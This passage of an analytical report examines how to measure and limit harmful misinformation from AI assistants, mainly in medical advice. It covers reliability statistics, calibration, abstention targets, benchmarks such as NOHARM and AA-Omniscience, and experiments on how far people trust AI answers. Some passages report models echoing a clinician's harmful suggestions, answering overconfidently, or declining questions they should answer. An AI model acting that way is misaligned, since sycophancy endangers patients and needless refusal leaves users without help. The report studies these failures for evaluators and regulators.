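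Raman and colleagues accept either the average or the upper end of the range as the basis for comparison. If the range overlaps the threshold, they say evaluators should do more work with a larger sample. The upper end is the better choice for misinformation, mainly because of incentives. If evaluators use the average, a company can benefit from testing too little, since a small test that happens to find no errors produces an estimate of zero. MD+DI, a trade magazine for medical-device makers, warns that researchers tend to make the mistake of relying on such estimates, when what matters is the highest failure rate still possible in the whole population. After 10,000 answers with no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be about 1 in 3,300, or 300 people harmed each week in this example. If evaluators use the upper end, more testing usually helps the company, because it narrows the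 range.

Using average values in the spread formula is also misleading. If r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, its average is 0.7, and the formula gives 167 people harmed at the original error rate. But the formula gives 100 people when r is 0.5 and 500 when r is 0.9, which average 300. An evaluator who uses only the average r therefore underestimates even the expected harm by almost half.

Caution may keep a useful product off the market while its developer pays for more tests. Evaluators become excessively cautious if they take the worst plausible value for every factor and multiply them all, since the factors are unlikely all to be that bad at once. It makes more sense to combine the ranges first and then take the upper end of the result.

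### When a model should decline to answer

A developer can lower the severe-error rate without teaching the model anything new, by having it say "I don't know" more often. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech propose a scoring rule that rewards this. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Under the proposed rule, the instructions for each question state a confidence target, t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

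The penalty follows from simple arithmetic. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

When p equals t, the second part also equals t, so the expected score is zero, the same as for declining. The model gains by answering if p is higher than t and loses if it is lower. Targets of 50%, 75% and 90% therefore need penalties of 1, 3 (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and 9. A target of zero removes the penalty and restores ordinary grading.

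Severity could determine the target for p, the probability that an answer is correct. Let b be the benefit of a correct answer and h the harm from a wrong one, measured in the same units. Answering is worthwhile when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × h, so p must exceed h/(h + b). If a wrong watering schedule does as much harm as a right one does good, the target is 50%. If a wrong infant dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the target is 99%.

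Onward spread changes the target only if false and true answers spread differently. If people repeat both equally, the same multiplier applies to h and b and cancels out. If instead the wrong dose has a multiplier of 10 and the right dose a multiplier of 2, the harm becomes 495 times the benefit, and the target rises from 99% to about 99.8%.

The calculation also assumes that declining does no harm, which is true if the parent then rings a pharmacist. If the parent guesses instead, declining can do harm too. Suppose this harm is nine times as large as the benefit of a correct answer, and a wrong answer is still 99 times as harmful as a correct one is helpful. The target then falls from 99% to 90%, so a model that declined whenever it was less than 99% sure would leave some parents worse off.

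Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but they do not recommend setting penalties this way. They call it impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They prefer to state a target openly, even an arbitrary or random one, so that every developer knows the rules. That is sensible for a general test. The Berkeley proposal weakens the objection by setting a separate tolerance for each field, which largely fixes the application and the users. But the problem still varies within a field. In a single medical assistant, a mistake about vitamin C is much less dangerous than a mistake about insulin, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not distinguish between large and small errors.

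Even a well-chosen target cannot guarantee a low enough error rate. A well-calibrated model that follows a 99% target may still get up to 1% of its answers wrong. If every error were dangerous, guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 50,000 would require a target of 99.998%, with a penalty of 49,999 points for each mistake.

### Proving a very low error rate

Medical device makers can show that a product rarely fails by testing n units and accepting the product only if none fails. If the true reliability is R, the chance that all n units pass is R^n. To have 95% confidence that the reliability is at least R, they choose the smallest n for which a product with reliability R would pass no more than 5% of the time. This gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(R), rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm.

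| Reliability to show | Failure rate | Tests needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 99.998% | 1 in 50,000 | 149,786 |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The number of tests needed is about three times the number of uses per failure, so it takes few tests to show that a model meets the 95% standard that Raman and colleagues borrow for healthcare. But that standard is much too weak for a popular assistant, because a failure rate of 1 in 20 would allow 500,000 bad answers a week out of ten million. Under a guideline in Quality Magazine, 95% reliability is suitable for devices that pose a medium risk to patients, and high-risk devices need 99%.

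Raman and colleagues also give a much stricter example from emergency injectors, which deliver drugs for conditions such as severe allergic reactions. They state that the FDA requires 99.99% reliability, or one failure in 100,000, but 99.99% is one failure in 10,000. The intended figure is 99.999%, which the FDA recommends with 95% confidence in *Technical Considerations for Demonstrating Reliability of Emergency-Use Injectors* (2020).

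The missing 9 matters because the agency considers a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 too high. In its experience, that rate probably leads to an unacceptable number of injuries and may lead to recalls. The agency also rejects a standard of 1 in 1,000,000, which might delay products or cause shortages of the drug. Its compromise is 1 in 100,000, which recent applications show manufacturers can achieve. This reasoning depends on the emergency setting, where a patient may get only one chance to use the injector and cannot test it beforehand.

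The recommendation is not a legal requirement, and FDA web pages still listed it as a draft in March 2026. Even so, the trade magazine ONdrugDelivery reports that the agency has asked some manufacturers to show 99.999% reliability, including for injectors already on sale.

Even this standard might not be enough for the health assistant. One dangerous answer in 100,000 would still mean 100 a week, and five people would act on them. Onward spread would raise that to 10 people if r were 0.5 and to 50 if r were 0.9, which is above the limit of 20. An injector that fails harms only the patient who needed it, so its standard doesn't need to account for spread.

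Tests that allow no failures can also reject good products. A device with a failure rate of 0.5%, a tenth of what the 95% standard allows, would fail the 59-unit test about a quarter of the time. Allowing a few failures in a larger test makes this less likely. According to INCOSE (2016), a professional body for systems engineers, testing to the same standard requires 93 units if one may fail and 124 if two may. The device would fail the 93-unit test about 8% of the time.

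Most of the work in testing the health assistant would be grading its answers. If a doctor needed one minute to check each answer, a test of 149,786 answers would take about 2,500 hours, and a major update to the model could make the result obsolete. The questions would also have to resemble those that real users ask. A model might answer 150,000 tidy exam questions perfectly and still give a bad answer to a parent who leaves out the baby's weight.

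Injector makers can reduce the number of tests by using fault-tree analysis, which the FDA guidance describes. The analysis starts from the failure that matters, such as an injector that delivers no drug, and traces it back to faults in individual parts. Manufacturers measure the parts, estimate how often each fault occurs, and combine the results.

A developer could try something similar by adding a separate program that checks the assistant's answers. If the assistant makes one dangerous error in 10,000 answers and the checker misses one in five of those errors, one answer in 50,000 is dangerous and reaches a user. Showing the assistant's error rate takes 29,956 answers with no dangerous errors. Showing the checker's miss rate takes 14 dangerous answers, provided the checker catches them all. The combined claim is a little less certain than either of its parts, but supporting it this way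 takes far fewer answers than testing the combined rate directly.

This reduction depends on the assistant and the checker making mistakes independently. The FDA guidance tells manufacturers to consider whether a common cause could produce several faults at once, and AI developers would have even more reason to do so. If both programs learned from the same mistaken web pages, the checker could approve the assistant's errors, and the rate of dangerous answers would stay close to 1 in 10,000.

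## Tests of models: competence, calibration and severe errors

Every rule for combining competence, severity and spread requires an error rate, which developers estimate by testing a model on questions with known answers. Most tests measure the share of correct answers. An evaluator applying a misinformation threshold also needs to know whether the model is less confident when it is wrong, and how much harm its mistakes could do.

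### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. An evaluator groups the model's answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The evaluator then averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score compares the stated confidence in each answer with the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages the squared differences. On both measures, zero is the best score.

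Suppose two models each answer 100 questions about infant medicine and get 80 right. Model A's stated confidence is 80% on every answer. Model B's is 90% on 70 answers, all of them right, and 40% on the other 30, of which 10 are right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 80 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.067 = 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 | 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.6² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.075 |

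Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find errors. A hospital using model B could send the 30 low-confidence answers to a pharmacist and catch all 20 mistakes. If it used model A and sent 30 answers at random, it would catch about six. Model B has the better Brier score because the score depends partly on how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A threshold that limited only the calibration error would favour model A, even though it is less useful. Neither measure accounts for how severe the errors are.

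Developers can improve calibration after training by temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used 1,000 multiple-choice questions to find the constant for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The best value was 4.1, which means the raw probabilities were far too extreme. Scaling by this value reduced the expected calibration error to 0.046. Scaling does not change how answers rank by confidence, so it cannot enable a model like A to pick out its own mistakes.

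### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can guarantee how often a list of answers will include the correct one, even if the model is badly calibrated. Suppose a developer collects 99 dosing questions with known answers, records the probability that the model gave to each correct answer, and ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 20%, the system then lists, for each new question, every dose to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. The list will contain the correct dose at least 90% of the time.

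If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the probability the model assigns to its correct answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the top 90. An assistant could give the dose when the list contains only one dose, and refer the parent to a pharmacist when it contains several.

The guarantee holds only on average over all questions. If a tenth of the questions concern infants, the lists could contain the right dose for 94% of the other questions and only 54% of those about infants, and the overall figure would still be 90%. The guarantee also fails when real questions differ from the test questions. If the 99 test questions came from a textbook and real ones come from parents who leave out the baby's weight, the real questions may be much harder, and their correct answers will tend to fall near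 the bottom of the ranking.

A related method failed when the questions changed. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked small open models whether their own answers were correct and used questions with known answers to convert the replies into probabilities. A separate program released an answer only if its probability exceeded a threshold. Moon calibrated this system on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, then applied it to PopQA, which covers subjects from the popular to the obscure. With a threshold of 75%, it scored worse than a system that never answered. When Moon calibrated it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, it was cautious and did well at a threshold of 50%. A developer without graded questions from real users can't tell which result to expect.

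### Does less hallucination mean less confidence?

Raman and colleagues claim that models that hallucinate less are also less confident. If so, a competence score that rewarded confidence would penalise the safer models.

The claim holds for one way of reducing errors, which is to make a model more hesitant. Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to raise or lower its confidence. At the highest confidence setting, the model declined 7% of questions and got about 43% of all questions wrong. At the lowest, it declined 66.5% and got about 14% wrong, but its correct answers also fell, from about 50% of all questions to 20%.

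A model can also make fewer errors because it knows more, and then it has no reason to be less confident. Later training can even raise confidence while improving a model's scores under a rule that penalises wrong answers. Moon compared successive training stages of four open models. Between the first two stages, their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by about nine percentage points, while their scores on short factual questions improved under such a rule. The models were small, but the result shows that the Berkeley claim does not always hold.

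Raman and her co-authors also warn that reducing hallucination can make calibration worse, and a mathematical argument supports a version of this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model that has only learned to predict text will make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument depends on the model being calibrated, which here means that the probabilities it gives to pieces of text match how common they are in the training data. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" instead of inventing a birthday no longer matches that data, so Kalai and colleagues expect it to be poorly calibrated.

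A hospital needs calibration only in the ordinary sense, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that declines every doubtful question can meet that standard even if its output differs greatly from its training text. The mathematical result therefore does not force a choice between fewer hallucinations and useful confidence scores.

### Whether models follow a confidence target

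The simplest way to use a model's confidence is to tell it to answer only if its probability of being right exceeds a target. Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), using 4,326 short factual questions. All four declined more often as the target rose. But at targets of 75% and 90%, each gave so many wrong answers that it would have scored higher by declining every question.

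Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy in which the model answered each question twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With a target of 50%, where a wrong answer cancels out a right one, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. But under ordinary grading, it cut GPT-5's share of correct answers from 49% to 42%. A company competing on accuracy would therefore have a reason to leave the remedy out.

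Moon's results are a reason not to treat a high refusal rate as evidence of caution. At a target of 75%, the small open models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 50% to 90% barely changed the refusal rate. Without it, a higher target made the models decline slightly less. They barely responded to the target even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right. The leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the target, so they may not share this failure.

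GPT-4o made the opposite mistake in a multiple-choice test by Kumaran and colleagues. With a target of about 46%, it should have answered when it was 80% confident, but it declined half the time. The instructions described declining as asking an all-knowing model for help, which may have made declining more attractive. In ordinary use, a parent who gets no answer may have nobody else to ask.

Models already contain some of the information needed to decide better when to answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured whether ten open models leaned towards answering or declining just before they produced the first word. The measure separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but on average the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. A small program that read selected parts of the models' internal activity made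 the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often.

A regulator should therefore give little weight to an instruction such as "answer only if you are 99% sure" unless the developer shows that the model refuses more often as the required confidence rises, and that its remaining answers are as reliable as the instruction requires.

### Equal accuracy, unequal risk

AA-Omniscience tests a model's factual knowledge together with its willingness to decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and business. *AA-Omniscience* reported that, at launch, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. Scores have since risen so much that in October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy.

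The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only partially. The rate can therefore be much higher than the share of all replies that are wrong. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and declines 10, its hallucination rate is 50%, but only 10% of its replies are wrong.

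According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the most accurate model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which at its highest setting answers 79% of questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. That is roughly 57% of the questions it does not answer correctly, a share called the hallucination rate. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, so whatever their accuracy, they give wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions. The most accurate model therefore gives more wrong answers than either of them.

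A low hallucination rate doesn't prove competence, because a model that declined to answer anything would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8%.

Accuracy alone can hide most of the risk because it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. Suppose two models each answer 8,000 of 10,000 health questions correctly. Of the remaining 2,000, one model answers 5% wrongly and the other 60%, and they decline the rest. Both are 80% accurate, but the first gives 100 false answers and the second gives 1,200. Kalai and colleagues report a real case in which OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but answered more than three-quarters of the questions wrongly, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by declining to answer.

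Severity could reverse the ranking again. The first model would give 10 dangerous answers if one in 10 of its 100 errors were dangerous, while the second would give six if one in 200 of its 1,200 errors were. AA-Omniscience doesn't measure this difference, because it counts every wrong answer equally. Its net score also rewards guessing whenever an answer is more than 50% likely to be right, which is much too low a probability for advice on an infant's dose. The benchmark is a good test of whether a model declines questions it can't answer correctly, but a threshold for medicine needs a test that grades errors by the harm they could cause.

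### NOHARM: grading severity

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, built such a test from questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. They selected 100 of 4,356 electronic consultations, ten from each of ten specialties, after changing details that might identify patients. Specialists then chose ten variations of each case that should not affect the right advice, such as an irrelevant past illness, for a total of 1,100 test items.

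To decide what counted as a mistake, the researchers had eight language models suggest good and bad actions for each case, then reduced the suggestions to 4,249 distinct actions. Three doctors, including at least two specialists, rated each action separately from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a doctor should recommend the action, and 3 or less means a doctor should not. Recommending an action rated 1, or leaving out one rated 9, does the most harm and is a severe error. The harm counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed.

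In one example, a woman with advanced skin cancer has a dangerous reaction to an infusion and wants to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested continuing with a slower infusion and other drugs to reduce the reaction.

The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and the clinical tools did best. All the models did worse on the varied cases, so irrelevant details affected their advice.

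For comparison, the researchers calculated that if the doctor did nothing, there would be potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model they evaluated. Banning the models because of their errors could therefore increase harm if patients had no timely access to a specialist, though it might do little harm if one was available the same day.

The study also found that teams in which one model reviewed a different model's answer scored on average 2.6 percentage points higher than models reviewing their own answers, which suggests that different models' errors are partly independent. The gain depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and some teams did worse than a single model.

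NOHARM's error rates do not measure how often patients are injured. They are based on the assumption that a doctor treats the model's reply as complete and follows it. The cases were also puzzling enough for a doctor to consult a specialist. The automatic grader was strict, often counting an action as missing when the reply implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Still, the grader agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with each other.

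The overall scores give mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the ranking of the models stable. The researchers did not estimate that a severe injury is 24 times as bad as a mild one, so a regulator should not use the weights to calculate expected harm.

The test is also too small to show that severe errors are very rare. Even if a model made none in 100 independent cases, its true rate of severe errors could still be about 3%. The 1,000 variations add little, since a model that fails on one version of a case often fails on the others. The 1,100 items provide about as much information as 115 to 185 independent cases after a standard correction for this clustering. NOHARM can identify products that are plainly too dangerous, but it can't show that a product meets a limit of one error in 50,000 answers.

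### Doctors working with AI

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study with 101 American doctors in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six of the cases: two using conventional resources without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The researchers varied the order and graded the plans the same way as the models' answers.

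Doctors scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources alone, but still below the leading models working alone. Some doctors hardly used the assistant. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had included all its recommendations, even the inappropriate ones, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors or the assistant as they had used it.

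This is good evidence that access to AI improved written plans, because each doctor worked under all three conditions. The larger difference between doctors who actually used AI and those who did not is weaker evidence, since the users may have been more skilled or had easier cases. No patients received treatment based on the plans. For the Berkeley proposal, the study gives reason to doubt that a human decision-maker makes a sensitive use safe, because a doctor who can block bad advice can also discard a warning that the patient needed.

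### Harm from what an answer leaves out

More than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. The Berkeley threshold refers to misinformation, and an evaluator who took that to mean only false statements would miss most of these errors.

Suppose a parent asks how to care for a six-week-old baby with a fever. The assistant gives accurate advice about feeding and clothing but does not say that a fever at that age needs urgent medical attention. The parent may therefore stay at home. Because every sentence in the answer is true, a fact-checker would pass it, even though a doctor would call it dangerous.

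A test that counted only false statements would give a blank answer a perfect score. Yet in NOHARM's cases, doing nothing would carry potential for severe harm more than a third of the time. A developer could lower the rate of false statements by making answers shorter, and this could leave patients worse off.

A reasonable objection to counting omissions is that any answer leaves things out, and a company should not be responsible for every piece of advice that might have helped. The definition of misinformation suggests where to draw the line, because it includes misleading as well as false information. An omission could count when a user would reasonably take the answer as complete and the missing part could prevent severe harm. Under that rule, the assistant would fail for its answer to the parent of the feverish baby, but not for giving only the boiling point of water to someone who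 asked for it. An assistant that openly declined the medical question and directed the parent to a doctor would also pass, although a test like AA-Omniscience scores that referral no higher than a bare "I don't know".

### When the user is wrong

A model is more likely to answer correctly when the question is neutral than when the person asking already has the wrong idea. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the difference with 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested 21 versions of eight models, most of which have since been superseded. They gave each model a case alone, then with an expert's reasoning, then with the reasoning of a simulated clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis and suggested harmful next steps.

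The mistaken reasoning reduced the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. Expert reasoning raised the share by 20.4 points, but the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could improve its score by copying it.

The models also repeated dangerous advice. GPT-4o repeated 90.2% of the steps that doctors had rated as risking severe harm and 77.8% of those that risked death. Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 31.1% and 11.1%. Lopez and colleagues then ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs. Across all the models, this cut the repetition rate for potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain also helped.

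Raman and colleagues want a competence score to cover sycophancy and failure to correct false premises, and these results show that models can differ widely on both. The weaker models would give their worst answers to the people who most need correction.

### Using models as graders

Doctors can't grade every answer from every new model, so Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, used five language models as jurors. A small model, Ministral-14B, answered 3,000 medical questions from three existing tests. The jurors scored each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, including false information, psychological harm and loss of privacy. The researchers marked an answer "critical" if the jurors' median score for any kind of harm reached 0.4.

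The jurors marked 13.4% of the answers as critical in one set of exam questions, 9.0% in another, and 2.9% in a set based on research papers. False or incomplete information was the most common reason. The jurors differed widely. One gave scores for social harm that were about twice the average, while another gave scores for informational harm that were 0.4 times the average. Using the median limits the influence of one or two unusual jurors, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. Ministral-14B was also one of the five jurors, so it helped to grade its own answers.

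The researchers excluded 151 blank answers. In the first set of exam questions, 98 of 1,000 answers were blank, and counting them as failures would raise the critical share from 13.4% to 21.9%. A blank reply is less dangerous than a confident falsehood because a user would notice it. But counting blanks as failures changes the result by more than many of the differences between models.

NOHARM used automatic grading more safely than No-Harm-Jury. Doctors decided which actions were dangerous, and the grading model only had to recognise whether an answer contained them. Wu and colleagues checked the grading model's decisions against 1,410 judgements by doctors. No-Harm-Jury uses models to judge the harm itself, with a cut-off and weights that do not come from injury data. It could help to select answers for doctors to review, but its percentages are a poor basis for a legal limit.

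### From test scores to harm

A test gives each question a fixed weight, which may not match how often people ask it. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in 1% of dosing answers and 0.01% of all others. If dosing questions make up 1% of its traffic, about one answer in 5,000 is dangerous. If they make up 10%, the rate rises to about one in 900, although the model and its test scores are the same. Determining which rate applies requires records of real use.

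The product people use may also perform differently from the tested model. Wu and colleagues typed the 100 original NOHARM cases into several medical AI products by hand. For every system they had also tested automatically through its programming interface, the manual results were worse. The tests took place on different dates, so updates may explain part of the gap, but a regulator would still have good reason to test the finished product.

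Even a perfect test of the product would give only the probability of a dangerous answer. How people act on that answer can affect the expected harm as much as the error rate can, and researchers have to study people to measure this.

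## Experiments with people: when false answers change beliefs and decisions

Researchers estimate how often people believe a wrong answer and act on it by showing them a model's answers and recording what they decide. The better experiments include a control group that decides without the model. Many of them are about medicine, where doctors can agree beforehand on the right decision.

### Medical decisions with a chatbot

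In autumn 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults one or two of ten written medical scenarios (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). In one, the symptoms pointed to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

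When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

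Information was lost at two points in the conversations. First, users often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Partly as a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Second, in about half or more of those conversations, the user's final answer still contained no relevant condition. Users had to choose from an average of two suggestions, and only about a third of the models' suggestions were right. The advice users got also depended partly on luck. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

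This is a serious problem for any competence score from testing a model alone. On exam questions about the same conditions, models scored above 80% in several cases where fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. GPT-4o alone chose the right course of action 65% of the time and Llama 3 alone 49%, but neither model's users got above about 44%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their scores predicted real people's scores only weakly for the course of action and not at all for the conditions.

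The product rule for expected harm also leaves out cases where the model can give the right answer but the user ends up with the wrong one. An evaluator who knew only that the models missed the relevant conditions 5% of the time, and assumed that every user believed them, would expect 5% of users to miss the conditions, but more than 65% did. The chatbots did not cause all of those failures, since the control group also did badly. To find the increase in harm, an evaluator has to compare people who have the chatbot with people who don't.

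All three models are long out of date, so these percentages don't show how a current product would perform. A newer assistant might ask for the missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but think it's unclear whether users would benefit. They recommend testing with real users before any public release. The doctors in NOHARM's randomized study, who had a much newer model, also left many of its good suggestions out of their plans.

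*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* found that laypeople made better decisions with a well-performing symptom-checking app than on their own, but not with ChatGPT. Participants often ignored wrong recommendations, especially ChatGPT's, so a bad answer doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision.

### How often people accept a wrong answer

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took patients' questions from an online health forum and collected answers from doctors and from GPT-3. Four doctors sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 laypeople rated a mix of the answers without knowing their source. They judged 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, compared with 81% of the doctors' answers, and were about equally willing to follow both. GPT-3 is now an old model. The "low accuracy"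 group included answers that the doctors had mostly marked "maybe", and the doctors' answers were short forum replies, some of them carelessly written.

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot exchanges, five of which contained inaccurate advice. Depending on the exchange, between 11% and 36% of participants thought the inaccurate advice was accurate. The survey was small and exploratory. The researchers judged the advice's accuracy themselves, without a clinician, and showed everyone the exchanges in the same order.

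Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) ran the best-designed of the three studies, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They asked 192 American graduates without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions and showed them an AI answer to each. Half of the AI answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. The group that saw the AI answers with no extra information agreed with right answers 83% of the time and wrong ones 52% of the time.

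| Experiment | What counted as acceptance | Wrong or poor answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | Calling the answer valid | 87% |
| Denecke and Gabarron | Agreeing that the advice is accurate | 11% to 36% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Giving the same final answer as the AI | 52% |

The 52% doesn't show how many participants the AI misled and how many would have been wrong anyway, because no group answered the questions unaided. Each question had only two possible answers, so someone who ignored the AI and guessed at random would match a wrong answer half the time.

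Acceptance also depends on how plausible the mistake is. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, the least convincing error was advice to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous". The most convincing error blamed a headache with disturbed vision on eye strain or dehydration, a plausible everyday explanation. Testing people only with blatant errors would therefore make them seem harder to fool than they are. A fairer test would use mistakes the product has actually made.

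In the health assistant example, injuries would be four times as common if one person in five, rather than one in 20, acted on a dangerous answer and was harmed. A company that guesses this number badly can therefore undo a fourfold improvement in its error rate.

### Warnings and displayed uncertainty

Experiments mostly support Raman and colleagues' doubts about explicit warnings.

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had Americans read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The article swayed readers' reasoning whether the byline named a person or ChatGPT. In the first experiment, with 603 people, one group then saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The disclaimer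 made no significant difference. Another group first read a longer explanation of why AI text can be biased or false. They trusted AI less in general but relied on the article just as much.

A second experiment found that correcting the article's claims reduced its influence, and that the correction and the explanation together removed it. That is encouraging for social media, where a fact-checker can reply to a false post. But in a private chat about a baby's medicine, there is usually nobody else to see the answer and correct it.

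Telling people to be careful works no better. *Interacting with fallible AI* describes four experiments in which some participants were told to stay sceptical and check each piece of advice from an AI system that made mistakes. The instructions improved performance in only one. Denecke and Gabarron found no consistent pattern either, since the share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% with a disclaimer and from about 41% to 89% without one. However, a literature summary in *PaperTrail* (2026) includes research in which simple, persistent disclaimers were effective, so a warning that stays on the screen may work better than one that appears once.

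Unlike a general warning, a confidence score varies from answer to answer, but showing one did not improve people's accuracy in a study by Villavicencio and colleagues. The study tested three displays: a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and red shading behind uncertain words. Accuracy was 66% without a score and between 62% and 65% with one. The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% across right and wrong answers. With the diagram, people clicked on links for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and they searched the web less. Agreement with the AI did not rise in that group, but the drop in checking fits the Berkeley authors' worry that a model's statements about its limits can encourage people to rely on it.

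But the scores were poor. They came from GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers deliberately did not select them for quality, because current models often remain overconfident when they are wrong. A score that is high on every answer can't help people find errors, however it is displayed. *PaperTrail* also mentions two laboratory studies in which uncertainty cues reduced overreliance or helped people catch errors. The experiment is good evidence against expecting users to benefit from a typical confidence score, but it doesn't show what a well-calibrated score would do.

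Links to sources look more promising. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) varied whether an answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it had clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but more fluent models may produce fewer contradictions.

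Neither the ChatGPT disclaimer nor the instruction to be sceptical came close to the fivefold effect of the pharmacist prompt in the health assistant example. A regulator should not give a company credit for a warning until the company has measured the warning's effect.

### Political persuasion and accuracy

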